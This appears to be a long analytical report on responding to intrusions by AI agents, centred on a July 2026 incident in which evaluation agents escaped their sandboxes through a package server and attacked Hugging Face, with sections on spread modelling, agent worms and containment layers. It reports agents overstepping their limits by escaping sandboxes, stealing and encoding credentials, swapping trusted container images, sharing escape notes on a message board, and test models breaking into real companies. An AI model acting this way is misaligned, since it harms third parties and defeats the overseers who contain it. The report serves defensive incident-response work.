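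- a hash of the model file
- the source of the training data and the conditions on using it
- the settings and hardware the model ran with
- a hash of the container, the packaged environment in which the job ran
- a hash of each output, such as a table or a set of predictions

Responders who find a suspicious file can calculate its hash and search the bills of materials for a match. A match shows them which model, container and data were used to produce the file. If they learn that a software package was malicious, they can also use the bills of materials to list every system that included it.

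Radanliev and colleagues report that their system reproduced its records and results with 98.7 per cent fidelity. Their main test ran a standard data-analysis job, built around a model that predicts cancer outcomes, in a simulated research environment. The figure probably doesn't apply to an agent that installs packages and writes new programs as it works, because that agent would be much harder to inventory. They also warn that an attacker can fake an unsigned bill of materials. Tools for generating ordinary software bills of materials often produce different lists from the same input, so a mismatch between two lists doesn't prove tampering.

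| Record | What a valid check shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Build attestation | The named platform attested that it built this exact file from the stated source code. | Whether the source code is safe, and whether an intruder controlled the platform |
| Signed weights | These are the same weights that the named identity signed. | How the model behaves, what its training data contained, and whether somebody had stolen the signer's identity |
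| Signed AI bill of materials | The named identity signed this list, and the hashes on it match the files. | Whether the list is complete and was accurate when the signer made it |

Wiz's *What is the SLSA Framework?* makes a similar distinction for software. SLSA verifies the integrity of a build, while separate scanners look for vulnerabilities in the code. With AI models, integrity is even weaker evidence of safety. If OpenAI had signed every checkpoint of the model that drove the July intrusion, the valid signatures would have helped investigators establish which checkpoint was running, but nobody could have used them to predict what it would do.

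### A trusted name on the wrong image

An episode in July shows why recipients need to check more than a file's name. Artifactory kept copies of container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. When a workload requested an image by name, Artifactory could supply its copy instead of fetching a new one.

Beginning on 9 July, an agent exploited a previously unknown flaw in how Artifactory stored these copies. According to OpenAI, this left Artifactory holding an image from an outside account the agents controlled, filed under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, a hacking benchmark. The agent was trying to get the machine it had been told to attack to load this image. That would have given the agent control of the machine and let it complete its task. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any workload had fetched or run the image.

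Every ordinary sign of origin would have appeared correct when a workload requested that image, because the image would have come from OpenAI's own server under a trusted name. But the name was only a label pointing to content, and the agent had changed the content. Such labels are also easy to create. Elsewhere in the incident, an agent with a leaked password added a new label to an existing collection of images on an outside platform.

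A workload that pulled the image by its hash would have detected the substitute, which had different contents and therefore a different hash. A signature check would also have detected it if the workload required the expected signer. The expected hash or signer has to come from a place the agents can't change. If Artifactory had also supplied the list of approved hashes, an agent with administrator rights might have been able to replace both the image and the list.

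Hugging Face used hashes in this way after the attack. Agents had gained write access to its source code, so it needed to know whether they had changed anything it distributed. noze reports that the published container images and packages matched their expected hashes, and that a review found no unauthorised changes to the code. OpenAI's account, however, describes agents modifying a private code repository and opening a draft change, which was closed and deleted before it could take effect, so the review probably found only that no unauthorised changes remained. The matching hashes are good evidence that users received clean files, but as Dubach notes, they don't show that the intruder lacked write access.

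### Images, audio and video

Some incidents involve media, such as a cloned voice that persuades an employee to reveal a password. A media file can carry content credentials, a signed record that lists the tool that made the file and any later edits. These credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A file can also contain a watermark, a hidden pattern that a generator puts into the content itself. Either one could lead investigators to a particular generator, and the company that runs it might then find the customer in its logs.

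A careful attacker can easily defeat both content credentials and watermarks. Many websites remove content credentials from uploaded files, and a screenshot doesn't carry them over. Watermarks survive some copying, but heavy editing can destroy them, and often only the generator's developer can test for them reliably. An attacker can also choose a generator that adds neither, so their absence is not evidence that a person made the file. Neither would have helped much in July, when the evidence was mostly commands, credentials and code.

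### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face had no run identifiers because the runs belonged to somebody else, so it had to reconstruct the agents' actions from whatever traces they had left. It published the reconstruction on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which covers about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 clusters.

Much of the evidence came from a machine outside Hugging Face. The agents had taken over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and they launched the attack from there. According to the passages that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that machine while fighting off the intrusion. Staff matched the log entries to commands and to answers that the agents had submitted for their test, then compared them with Hugging Face's own logs. The agents had full control of the outside machine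 and could have altered anything on it, but they did not fully control all of Hugging Face's records. An action that appears in both places is therefore much better supported than one that appears only in the logs from the outside machine.

The volume was the main difficulty. Most of the agents' actions led nowhere, and the few that succeeded were hard to pick out. The timeline, which skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes at length, describes reconstruction by hand as impractical. noze gives the number of actions for each day:

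| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escape and setting up a way to send commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading between systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials and reaching source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, and cleanup |

Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, after hosted models refused to handle the attack data. noze identifies the hosted models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face also found that running the model itself kept the attack data inside the company. This would have been useful even if the hosted models had accepted the data, because the logs contained many credentials that might still have worked.

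The agents had encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, a plain scan of the logs therefore found only 25 per cent of the stolen secrets, and Hugging Face found the rest after working out the encoding. A team that stopped after the plain scan would have had a list of exposed credentials that looked complete but lacked most of them.

The reconstruction warrants caution because it includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and a language model did much of the decoding. In July, noze also noted that no outside investigator had confirmed it. OpenAI's August report is a partial check because OpenAI had its own records of the same events. The two accounts agree on the overall course of the attack.

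The accounts disagree about when agents gained full control of the outside machine. noze, following Hugging Face, dates the first commands with full control to 04:01 on 9 July. In OpenAI's chronology, agents first ran code there at 08:30, and full control is first confirmed at 11:34. The companies may have had logs from different runs. The gap doesn't affect who was responsible, but it suggests that the times in either account may not all be exact.

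### How the two investigations met on 20 July

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the disclosures by Hugging Face and OpenAI as accounts of the same intrusion "from opposite ends". For several days, Hugging Face had a detailed record of an attacker it couldn't identify, while OpenAI was investigating what looked like a problem confined to its own systems.

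While investigating the 19 July alert, OpenAI found that an earlier ExploitGym run had used a file on an outside storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Analysing that file led the security team to a single account on the platform, where the agents had been keeping tools and stolen data. The files OpenAI preserved from the account included Hugging Face credentials, so on 20 July it contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced.

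OpenAI reports that Hugging Face then supplied three pieces of evidence:

- It had already revoked and replaced two of the credentials during its response to the attack.
- The hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server appeared in its investigation.
- The same Organization 1 account appeared there too.

Together, the credentials, the shared account and the hostname make a coincidence very unlikely, but the credentials alone would not have been conclusive. The agents had passed stolen data through public services, so somebody else might have picked up the same credentials, and OpenAI writes only that the match made it "possible" that both companies were investigating one incident. The shared account has a similar weakness, because its password had leaked publicly before the agents found it. It also isn't fully independent of the credentials, since OpenAI found them in that account.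 The hostname adds the most, because it identified an internal package server that OpenAI ran. An unrelated attacker could have had the same stolen passwords, but would have had little reason to involve that server.

This evidence tied the attack to OpenAI's systems but not to particular runs or models. Hugging Face's timeline refers mostly to "the agent", as if there were only one. OpenAI's records showed agents from many separate runs, most using an unreleased research model and some using GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could also trace individual actions, and it attributed one case of running code on a Hugging Face server to a GPT-5.6 agent. A victim usually can't trace actions this precisely without the developer's help, because the developer has the logs that distinguish one run from another.

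The companies might have made the connection earlier. They were already in contact on 17 July, three days before they compared evidence, though it isn't clear whether Hugging Face had noticed the hostname by then. If it had, sending OpenAI a short list of the hostnames and outside accounts in its logs could have identified the attacker before 19 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

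## How does the speed of spread limit the time to respond?

An incident may keep growing while investigators trace the attack. Whether responders can catch up depends largely on the reproduction number (R), the average number of new compromises that one compromised unit causes before its removal. If R is above 1, the incident tends to grow. If R is below 1, it shrinks as long as the team keeps up its rate of removal, although it can still do a lot of damage before it ends.

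### What spreads and what to count

Before calculating anything, a team has to choose whether a "unit" is a machine, an account or an agent. The right choice depends on what is spreading.

| What spreads | What to count | A misleading count |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious package | Publisher accounts that released infected packages | Infected versions, because one account can release dozens in minutes |
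| A stolen credential | Accounts and machines where the intruder used it | Machines the intruder could contact but did not control |
| An instruction passed between agents | Agents that stored the instruction or passed it on | Harmful commands that agents ran |
| A technique shared through common storage | Runs that used the technique after reading about it | Messages on the subject |

Counting harmful commands to track the spread is particularly risky. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction that agents save in their own settings and pass on to other agents. When they restricted which commands the agents could run, the harmful part never ran, but agents still passed the instruction on in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 76 per cent without the restriction. A monitor that counted harmful commands would have shown zero while the instruction kept spreading.

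Responders also need to count infected machines using a source the attacker can't edit. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) driven by a language model. The worm sometimes rewrote its own code, so the researchers did not treat its logs as proof of spread and also checked each machine directly for signs such as a running copy of the worm.

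Spread between organisations is harder to count. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, lists shared models, data flows and software dependencies among the routes by which a failure in one system can reach another. Each organisation usually sees only its own part of the spread, so its count will tend to be too low.

### A model of early growth

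Suppose each compromised unit causes β (beta) new compromises per hour, and responders remove compromised units at a rate of γ (gamma) per hour. If I is the number of units compromised at a given moment, it changes at the rate

dI/dt = βI − γI = (β − γ)I.

Starting from I₀ units, the number after t hours is therefore

I(t) = I₀ × exp((β − γ)t).

With a removal rate of γ, a unit stays compromised for 1/γ hours on average. It causes β new compromises in each of those hours, so R = β/γ.

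For example, if β = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, each compromised unit causes one new compromise every two hours and stays compromised for ten hours on average, so R is 5. The number of compromised units grows at a rate of 0.4 per hour and doubles about every 1.7 hours.

| Hours after the first compromise | Expected number of compromised units |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 25 |
| 12 | 120 |
| 24 | 14,800 |

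A team that responds after four hours has about five units to deal with, while one that waits a day has about 14,800. At this rate, a delay of five and a half hours, like OpenAI's on 19 July, would multiply the number of compromises by about nine, although nobody has published the actual growth rate for that incident.

To bring R below 1 by removal alone, the team has to raise γ above 0.5, which means cutting the mean time to removal to less than two hours. Thapa and colleagues include the time from detection to containment among their five criteria for judging AI systems in critical infrastructure. That measure is useful, but R depends on a longer period that begins at the compromise. If a team needs the full 60 minutes that Microsoft allows between declaring an incident and containing it, it has only one hour left to notice the compromise and declare the incident.

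A few slow removals can also keep an incident growing even when most are fast. Suppose a team removes 95 per cent of compromised units within half an hour but takes 48 hours to find the remaining 5 per cent. The mean time to removal is then about 2.9 hours and R is about 1.4, so the incident keeps growing. Finding the missed units sooner would help more than removing the obvious ones faster.

Because γ is a share of the compromised units, the model also assumes that the team's capacity grows with the outbreak, but real teams have a limit. Suppose staff can remove at most 20 units an hour. Forty compromised units cause 20 new compromises an hour, so beyond 40 the outbreak grows even if staff work at full capacity. In the example, the outbreak reaches that size after about nine hours. From then on, the team can stop the growth only by lowering β, for instance by cutting the connections through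 which the attack spreads.

Lowering β works at any stage, but the team must prevent more than 1 − 1/R of new compromises, which is 80 per cent when R is 5. Responders also need the growth rate to work out how long they have, because R alone is not enough. If β were 0.005 and γ were 0.001, R would still be 5, but the number of compromised units would take about a week to double.

### Lessons from internet worms

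Most of this theory comes from the study of human disease, and security researchers adapted it to computer worms. On 19 July 2001, the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours, peaking at 2,000 a minute. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues used the worm's behaviour to simulate how quickly a defence would have had to react.

"Internet Quarantine: Requirements for Containing Self-Propagating Code" compared blacklisting, which blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, with content filtering, which blocks any traffic that matches a worm's signature. A defence counted as fully effective if, in 95 per cent of outbreaks, it kept infections to 1 per cent of vulnerable machines over 24 hours. To meet that standard, blacklisting had to react within 20 minutes of each infection, while content filtering had to react within two hours of the start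 of the outbreak.

The 20-minute limit follows from β. Each infected machine tried ten addresses a second, chosen at random from about 4.3 billion, of which 360,000 belonged to vulnerable machines. It therefore found a new victim about every 20 minutes. If the defence blocked the machine sooner than that, R stayed below 1. Content filtering allowed more time because a single signature could block every copy of the worm at once.

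Content filtering's advantage over blacklisting may be much smaller against AI-driven attacks. Moore and colleagues note that if every copy of a worm looks different, content filtering works no better than blacklisting. Guan and colleagues' worm writes a new attack for each target, and Zhang and colleagues found that an instruction changes as successive agents retell it. A team probably shouldn't count on a single signature to stop either the worm or the instruction.

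Fast worms leave very little time to respond. For a worm ten times as fast as Code-Red, Moore and colleagues found that blacklisting had to react within 3 minutes to keep infections to 10 per cent, and content filtering within 18 minutes. These figures assume that every machine takes part. When only the 100 best-connected internet providers filtered traffic, the worm still reached at least 18 per cent of vulnerable machines however fast the providers reacted, even though they covered 99.7 per cent of the paths between networks. In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, too fast for responders to meet before acting.

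Another approach is to slow the spread before anyone detects it. In 2002, Williamson proposed a throttle that limits how often a machine can connect to machines it hasn't contacted before. According to Moore and colleagues, a throttle on every machine could make a worm spread up to ten times more slowly without much effect on legitimate traffic, but its spread would still be exponential.

Their model has no removal, however, so a throttle can only slow growth in it. With removal, a throttle can also reverse growth. In the worked example, a tenfold reduction in β, from 0.5 to 0.05, lowers R from 5 to 0.5, so the outbreak shrinks even though responders work no faster. Limiting how many new machines or accounts an agent may contact per hour should help for the same reason, though an agent doing legitimate research may need to contact many of them.

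### Package worms since 2025

The Shai-Hulud worm is the best-known recent case of self-copying software. It spread through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported in its 23 September alert, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), that the worm had compromised more than 500 packages.

The worm searched an infected machine for credentials, including keys to code repositories and cloud services. NCSC NZ's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) explains that the worm then logged in to the registry as the compromised developer and spread through that developer's packages. Anyone who installed one of those packages and also published packages could become the next source. The value of β therefore depended on how often developers installed new versions and how many of them published packages.

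Later waves kept the same basic method. In November 2025, WASOC's *NPM Supply Chain Compromise Activity*, an advisory from the government of Western Australia, described a destructive variant that stole credentials during package installation, so developers could become victims without ever using the package.

On 11 May 2026, a wave called Mini Shai-Hulud began with 84 malicious files, released within six minutes across 42 packages from one project. By the end of the day, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, had found 373 malicious versions across 169 npm packages. Somebody released the worm's source code the next day and copycats followed, so removing the original group's packages might not have ended the spread. Sonatype's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* reports another wave on 4 August with 2,225 infected versions. Sonatype sells software security tools, but its report fits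 the pattern of earlier waves, in which the worm kept returning.

These figures are hard to compare because CISA counted packages and Sonatype counted versions. In May there were more than two infected versions for every infected package. The August wave may have been larger than the first, but the two totals don't show by how much.

The May figures also show that counting files instead of compromises can distort an estimate of the speed of spread. The initial burst, from 1 malicious file to 84 in six minutes, came from a single compromised release system, so it counts as one compromise. Treating it as exponential growth would give a doubling time of under a minute and predict more than 10¹⁹ malicious files after an hour, but there were a few hundred versions by the end of the day. To estimate R, investigators would need to know which publishers infected which others, and when. They would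 also need to know when each publisher lost the ability to release more malicious versions, for example because the registry revoked a token.

### Tests of spread between agents

Researchers first tested self-copying prompts in fairly simple settings. In 2024, Morris II spread a prompt among AI email assistants, and Prompt Infection passed malicious instructions directly from one language model to another. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), both relied on attacks built by hand for particular applications, and neither infection persisted between sessions.

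Zhang and colleagues tested an instruction that did persist, using a private test network running OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active instances. A trial counted as a success only if a newly exposed agent saved the instruction, acted on it after a restart and passed it on. They ran 50 trials of each combination of three delivery routes, three kinds of harmful payload and five language models, or 2,250 in all. The attack succeeded in 63 per cent of trials overall, from 40 per cent with the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent with Minimax-M2.5.

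They also followed 90 chains for up to five steps. Chains lasted 4.8 steps on average when the instruction travelled in an installable package, but only 3.0 when each agent had to write it out again, because the wording became vaguer and less forceful. In another 90 trials, no agent removed the instruction by itself over five restarts, so γ was zero unless somebody intervened.

Zhang and colleagues use these results to calculate "R₀" values between 2.00 and 4.20. They multiply the success rate by five, the number of other agents they assume each agent contacts in each cycle of interaction. The result is the number of new infections in one cycle, which is closer to β than to R, because an infected agent goes on infecting others in later cycles. When they include a removal rate of 5 per cent per cycle, the ratio of spread to removal is between 21 and 32. Someone who read 4.20 as R would expect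 an outbreak to shrink if defenders blocked about three-quarters of new infections, but in the researchers' model defenders would have to block almost 99 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues project that even if operators cleaned half of all infected agents in every cycle, between 37 and 58 per cent would remain infected. They conclude that more frequent cleaning can't contain the outbreak, but their equations imply that cleaning more than about 67 to 81 per cent per cycle, depending on the language model, would bring R below 1. Few operators could clean that many if a cycle lasts minutes, but some might if it lasts a day. The projection also depends on the assumption of five contacts per cycle. With one contact per cycle and the average success rate, cleaning half of the infected agents would end the outbreak.

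The worm that Guan and colleagues built attacks machines instead of persuading agents. It ran on an openly available model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor. The researchers released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, it copied itself to 20.4 machines per run, or about one every eight hours. Only 44 per cent of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but its copies kept retrying the difficult targets.

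The worm would probably spread a good deal more slowly on a real network. In the test, every machine had at least one known weakness, no security software was running, and nobody tried to remove the worm. The copies also shared a pool of processors, which may have made them faster than they would be in a real attack. The test can't give a value for R, because nobody removed any copies.

Guan and colleagues' experiment with an AI-driven worm suggests that patching gives less protection than it used to. A traditional worm has a fixed set of attacks, and defenders can stop it by closing the holes they use. The AI-driven worm could try other attacks. On three additional machines, it also exploited weaknesses that became public only after its model's training had ended, and 41 of 67 attempts succeeded. Defenders therefore have less time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks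 on it. Cleaning a machine without fixing its weakness may achieve little, because a surviving copy of the worm can infect it again.

### Action counts in the Hugging Face case

The daily totals that Hugging Face published count actions, so they do not measure how its intrusion spread. They fell by 70 per cent from 9 to 10 July, then rose almost sevenfold on 11 July, the day agents broke into the company's servers. A team that treated actions as compromises would have concluded on 10 July that the attack was fading.

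The totals measure activity, not spread. They include the many failed actions and some that were never meant to change anything. Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira, quoted in Fortune (2026), said the agent made every destructive request to the cloud service as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out.

A count of machines under the agents' control would be better. noze reports that on 11 July, an agent gained full control of one server and then set up its own programs on eleven. The agent probably installed these programs in one deployment rather than through a chain of infections from server to server, so the figure doesn't give R directly. The next day the agent reached 181 devices on the company's private network, but these don't belong in the count because reaching a device isn't the same as controlling it.

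The estimated speed of spread also depends on the period used. As Dubach notes, Hugging Face later clarified that the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, of which about two and a half were inside its own systems. Dividing the number of compromised servers by the longer period would make the spread look little more than half as fast as it was.

Failed actions still matter because they show how hard an attacker is trying. Hugging Face concluded that language-model agents can test more paths than earlier attackers and replace failed paths faster. A burst of failures is therefore a reason to expect β to rise, though it doesn't measure β.

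### Where the model fails

The model describes averages, which are unreliable when there are only a few cases. If a monitor records two new compromises in one hour and four in the next, the true rate may not have risen. At a constant rate, the later hour would contain at least four of the six about a third of the time. For 20 and then 40 compromises, the chance of so large an increase at a constant rate is below 1 per cent. But waiting for ten times as many cases takes almost six hours in the worked example, and by then the incident may be nearly too large for the team to keep up with. Checking whether growth continues over several short intervals gives somewhat earlier warning than waiting for the total to pass a fixed threshold.

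Chance also affects the course of an outbreak. In the worked example, one outbreak in five would die out even though R is 5, because responders would happen to remove the first few units before those units infected others. Other outbreaks happen to spread quickly at the start. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code-Red. After four hours, the average outbreak had infected 55 per cent of vulnerable machines, but one in twenty had infected more than 80 per cent. They advise against designing a defence for the average case, because such a defence would regularly fail.

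Some units also spread an attack far more than others. Suppose an intruder steals 100 credentials, of which 98 lead to no further compromises and 2 lead to 250 each. R is 5, but a responder who checks 20 of them at random has a 64 per cent chance of finding only harmless ones. In the Hugging Face incident, according to noze, a configuration error had given a shared service account far too much power, and at 22:43 on 11 July its stolen credential gave access to several clusters at once. In such cases, starting with the most powerful credentials makes more sense than working through a list in order.

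The formula also ignores saturation, so it predicts 14,800 compromises after a day even on a network of 33 machines. As an attack runs out of new targets, its growth rate falls roughly in proportion to the share of vulnerable units not yet compromised. Guan and colleagues saw growth that was linear at first and then slowed as the worm reached the limits of the network and the machines that were hardest to attack. A team that looks only at new cases could mistake this slowdown for containment, so it should also check how many vulnerable units are left.

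Estimating R from the complete record of an outbreak can be misleading for a related reason. Every compromised unit except the first has exactly one source, so if 21 units were compromised, together they caused 20 compromises, an average of just under 1 each, however fast the attack spread. Investigators should use only units compromised early in the outbreak, when there were still plenty of targets.

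The model fails most badly when agents share a message board. In ordinary spread, more compromised units mean more new compromises. On a message board, one note can reach every reader at once, however few agents have already adopted the technique. If N runs read the board and each of the remaining ones adopts the technique at a rate of a per hour, the number of adopters after t hours is

I(t) = N × (1 − exp(−at)).

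With 1,000 runs and a = 0.5, about 390 would adopt the technique in the first hour and about 865 within four hours, whereas the worked example has only five compromised units after four hours. Adoption on the board is fastest at the start, so there is no slow early phase in which a monitor could detect a trend.

Stopping the roughly 1,200 agents on the July board one at a time would have left the notes in place for the remaining agents, so responders needed to remove the notes and prevent agents from setting up another board. OpenAI's earlier rebuild of Artifactory had removed the notes but had not prevented a new board.

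## How is a running AI system contained?

A sandbox limits what an AI system can do in every run, from the start. Responders impose quarantine after an alert, on a particular run, account, machine or model. In the growth model, a sandbox mainly lowers β, because agents can reach fewer new targets, and quarantine mainly raises γ, because responders remove compromised units sooner.

Quarantine only works if somebody notices the problem in time. A sandbox doesn't depend on detection, but it has to leave some openings for legitimate work, and agents may misuse them. OpenAI's agents needed software packages, so their sandboxes could reach Artifactory. Once responders have stopped the work, they can close such openings too. On 20 July, OpenAI initially denied all outbound traffic from its research sandboxes.

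### The layers of a sandbox

The innermost layer separates the agent's programs from the machine they run on. A container does this with little overhead, but it shares the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, with every other container on that machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent usually has to get through more barriers to reach the machine underneath. OpenAI now requires sandboxes based on virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted model code.

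Network rules also limit the sandbox's connections. The safest default is to block all egress (traffic leaving the sandbox) and then allow a short list of destinations. A firewall has to enforce the rules from somewhere the agent can't reach, because an agent with full control of a machine can usually change that machine's own rules. On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to create load balancers (which direct incoming traffic) in OpenAI's cloud environment. This potentially exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI is adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries, and a second, independent set of network rules.

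Shared services can undo both of these layers. On 9 July, an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine beneath its sandbox tried to reach the internet. The network rules blocked it, but they made an exception for Artifactory, which the agents could manipulate, and it got out that way. Raftari (2026) argues in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* that teams should treat package servers and caches as security boundaries. For example, a team might give agents a read-only collection of approved packages and separate storage for each run. Agents then couldn't leave each other notes in either one, but a task that needed an unapproved package would fail. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes.

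Staff also need a separate control plane, the set of systems they use to start, watch and stop runs. Raftari recommends that logs and stop commands use accounts and machines that the agents can't access. By the time the agents in OpenAI's report were shut down on 19 July, they had administrator rights over a cluster, had read credentials for the security sensors, and had replaced parts of the test's infrastructure. The report doesn't describe them interfering with the shutdown, but with somewhat more access they might have been able to block a stop command.

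Extra layers help much less if they can all fail for the same reason. As an invented example, suppose a sandbox has three layers, and each fails in one run out of 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one run out of a million, so the chance of at least one escape in 30,000 runs is about 3 per cent. If all three layers instead depend on one shared service, and agents take over that service in one run out of 1,000, the same 30,000 runs would produce about 30 escapes. The July agents were harder to contain than the agents in this example in one respect, because an agent that found a way out could tell the others.

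### How well isolation holds in tests

Researchers have begun to measure how often models can break out of containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (March 2026) introduced a benchmark of deliberately weakened containers and gave each model five attempts at each task. Large frontier models had high success rates on tasks that a security professional would probably solve in under half an hour. These tasks covered common mistakes in setting up containers, so the result applies to many real systems. It is less informative about well-configured sandboxes, because every container in the benchmark had a known kind of weakness.

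Five attempts can show that a model is able to escape, but they are far too few to rule it out. If a model fails all five times, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate still runs up to 43 per cent. The benchmark narrows this range by pooling results from tasks of similar difficulty. But if a model escapes in one run in 1,000, as in the example above, five trials would almost certainly miss it.

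Other tests measure whether an agent avoids risky actions on its own. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes RedCode, which tested 19 language models on more than 4,000 cases involving risky code. Agents were more likely to refuse risky actions on the operating system than to reject code with subtle bugs. Such refusals are useful, but a team shouldn't rely on them as a boundary, because a model can misjudge whether an action is risky.

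Instructions can greatly reduce how often models attack infrastructure outside their assigned task. OpenAI built a test to measure this after the July incident. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by more than 99 per cent when the models ran with the instructions and supporting software from OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI doesn't give the original rate, so it isn't clear how many attacks would remain. If 99 per cent of the roughly 700 agents that joined the July attack had stayed out of it, about seven would still have taken part, and one agent may be enough to carry out an attack.

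Agents also push harder against a boundary when they are stuck. In OpenAI's tests, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Raftari suggests giving agents an approved way to finish, such as reporting that they are blocked or asking for help. Evaluators can also remove impossible tasks, but it is hard to know in advance which ones are impossible when a test is meant to find out what a new model can do.

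### Boundaries that nobody had closed

OpenAI's agents got past a boundary that was meant to be closed and was mostly closed, but in the tests that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, the boundary was open from the start. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises run with Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

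Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to get further in.
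- An internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. It identified the three incidents the next day, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything. The quick shutdown in July therefore did not limit the harm done weeks or months earlier.

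Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, so about one in 23,500 led to a known breach. That rate is a minimum, because Anthropic later found a fourth incident that the review had missed. It is also a poor guide to how a model behaves when the boundary is open, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of those runs had internet access.

Google had the same kind of failure. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular. Here too, the model wasn't supposed to have internet access, and the fictional target had the name of a real company. Gemini guessed a password in one case and used exposed credentials in the other two. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that the model stopped after determining the systems were real,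 that no damage resulted, and that the company didn't regard the behaviour as misalignment.

ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google saw no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. That assessment seems too generous, since Gemini stopped only after entering real systems, and the model's own judgement is the only safeguard known to have worked. Anthropic's cases show that this judgement can be unreliable. Opus 4.7 identified its target as real and carried on, while Mythos 5 reasoned that it might be on the real internet and then concluded that it wasn't.

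Irregular has confirmed that the Gemini incident had the same causes as the incidents at other developers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was "unintentionally made available". OpenAI has reported a similar misconfiguration in one of Irregular's tests of OpenAI models, and Sabin lists Meta among the affected companies. The number of incidents is still unclear because Irregular's account of its investigation gave no total, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

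A shared cause across several developers suggests that responsibility was unclear. An unnamed source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the tests would run. Irregular says it has fixed all known issues on its side. Semafor reports that Irregular has also cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new containment process.

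A sandbox boundary left open is much easier to fix than one that agents can break through. Before each run, an evaluator can try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox. This takes seconds and would probably have exposed the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. The company now asks outside evaluators to verify that configuration before every evaluation. By default, the only permitted outside connection is to the model.

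The same check wouldn't have found the route OpenAI's agents used, because that route didn't exist until an agent exploited a flaw. To find such routes, Anthropic asks evaluators to have the model try to escape before the real test begins, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic checked transcripts from its own recent evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software. It did find models using misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

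Anthropic also changed how evaluators should describe boundaries to a model. They should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A model that is told it has no access and then finds itself online has a reason to think the internet is simulated. An instruction not to access the internet remains clear even when the network rules fail.

Some evaluators deliberately give agents internet access, as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did in its tests. ComplexDiscovery reports that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unsanctioned actions, but no agent escaped its sandbox. An agent with internet access can do harm without breaking any technical barrier, so evaluators have to rely on instructions and on monitors that can stop a run.

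### Graded responses and their costs

After an alert, responders rarely know how serious the problem is. *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, by Dehghantanha and Homayoun, recommends reducing an agent's freedom in steps and having a way to stop it outright. OpenAI's response in July adds another step, locking the model's weights.

| Response | What it does | Cost in service | Effect on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
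| Pause tools | The agent can no longer act, but its session stays open. | One task waits. | Preserves the agent's current state |
| Switch to dry run | The system simulates the agent's actions. | Results may be useless if later steps need real answers. | Shows what the agent would have done, unless it notices |
| Require human approval | A person checks each sensitive action first. | Work slows to the speed of the reviewers. | Adds a record of requests and decisions |
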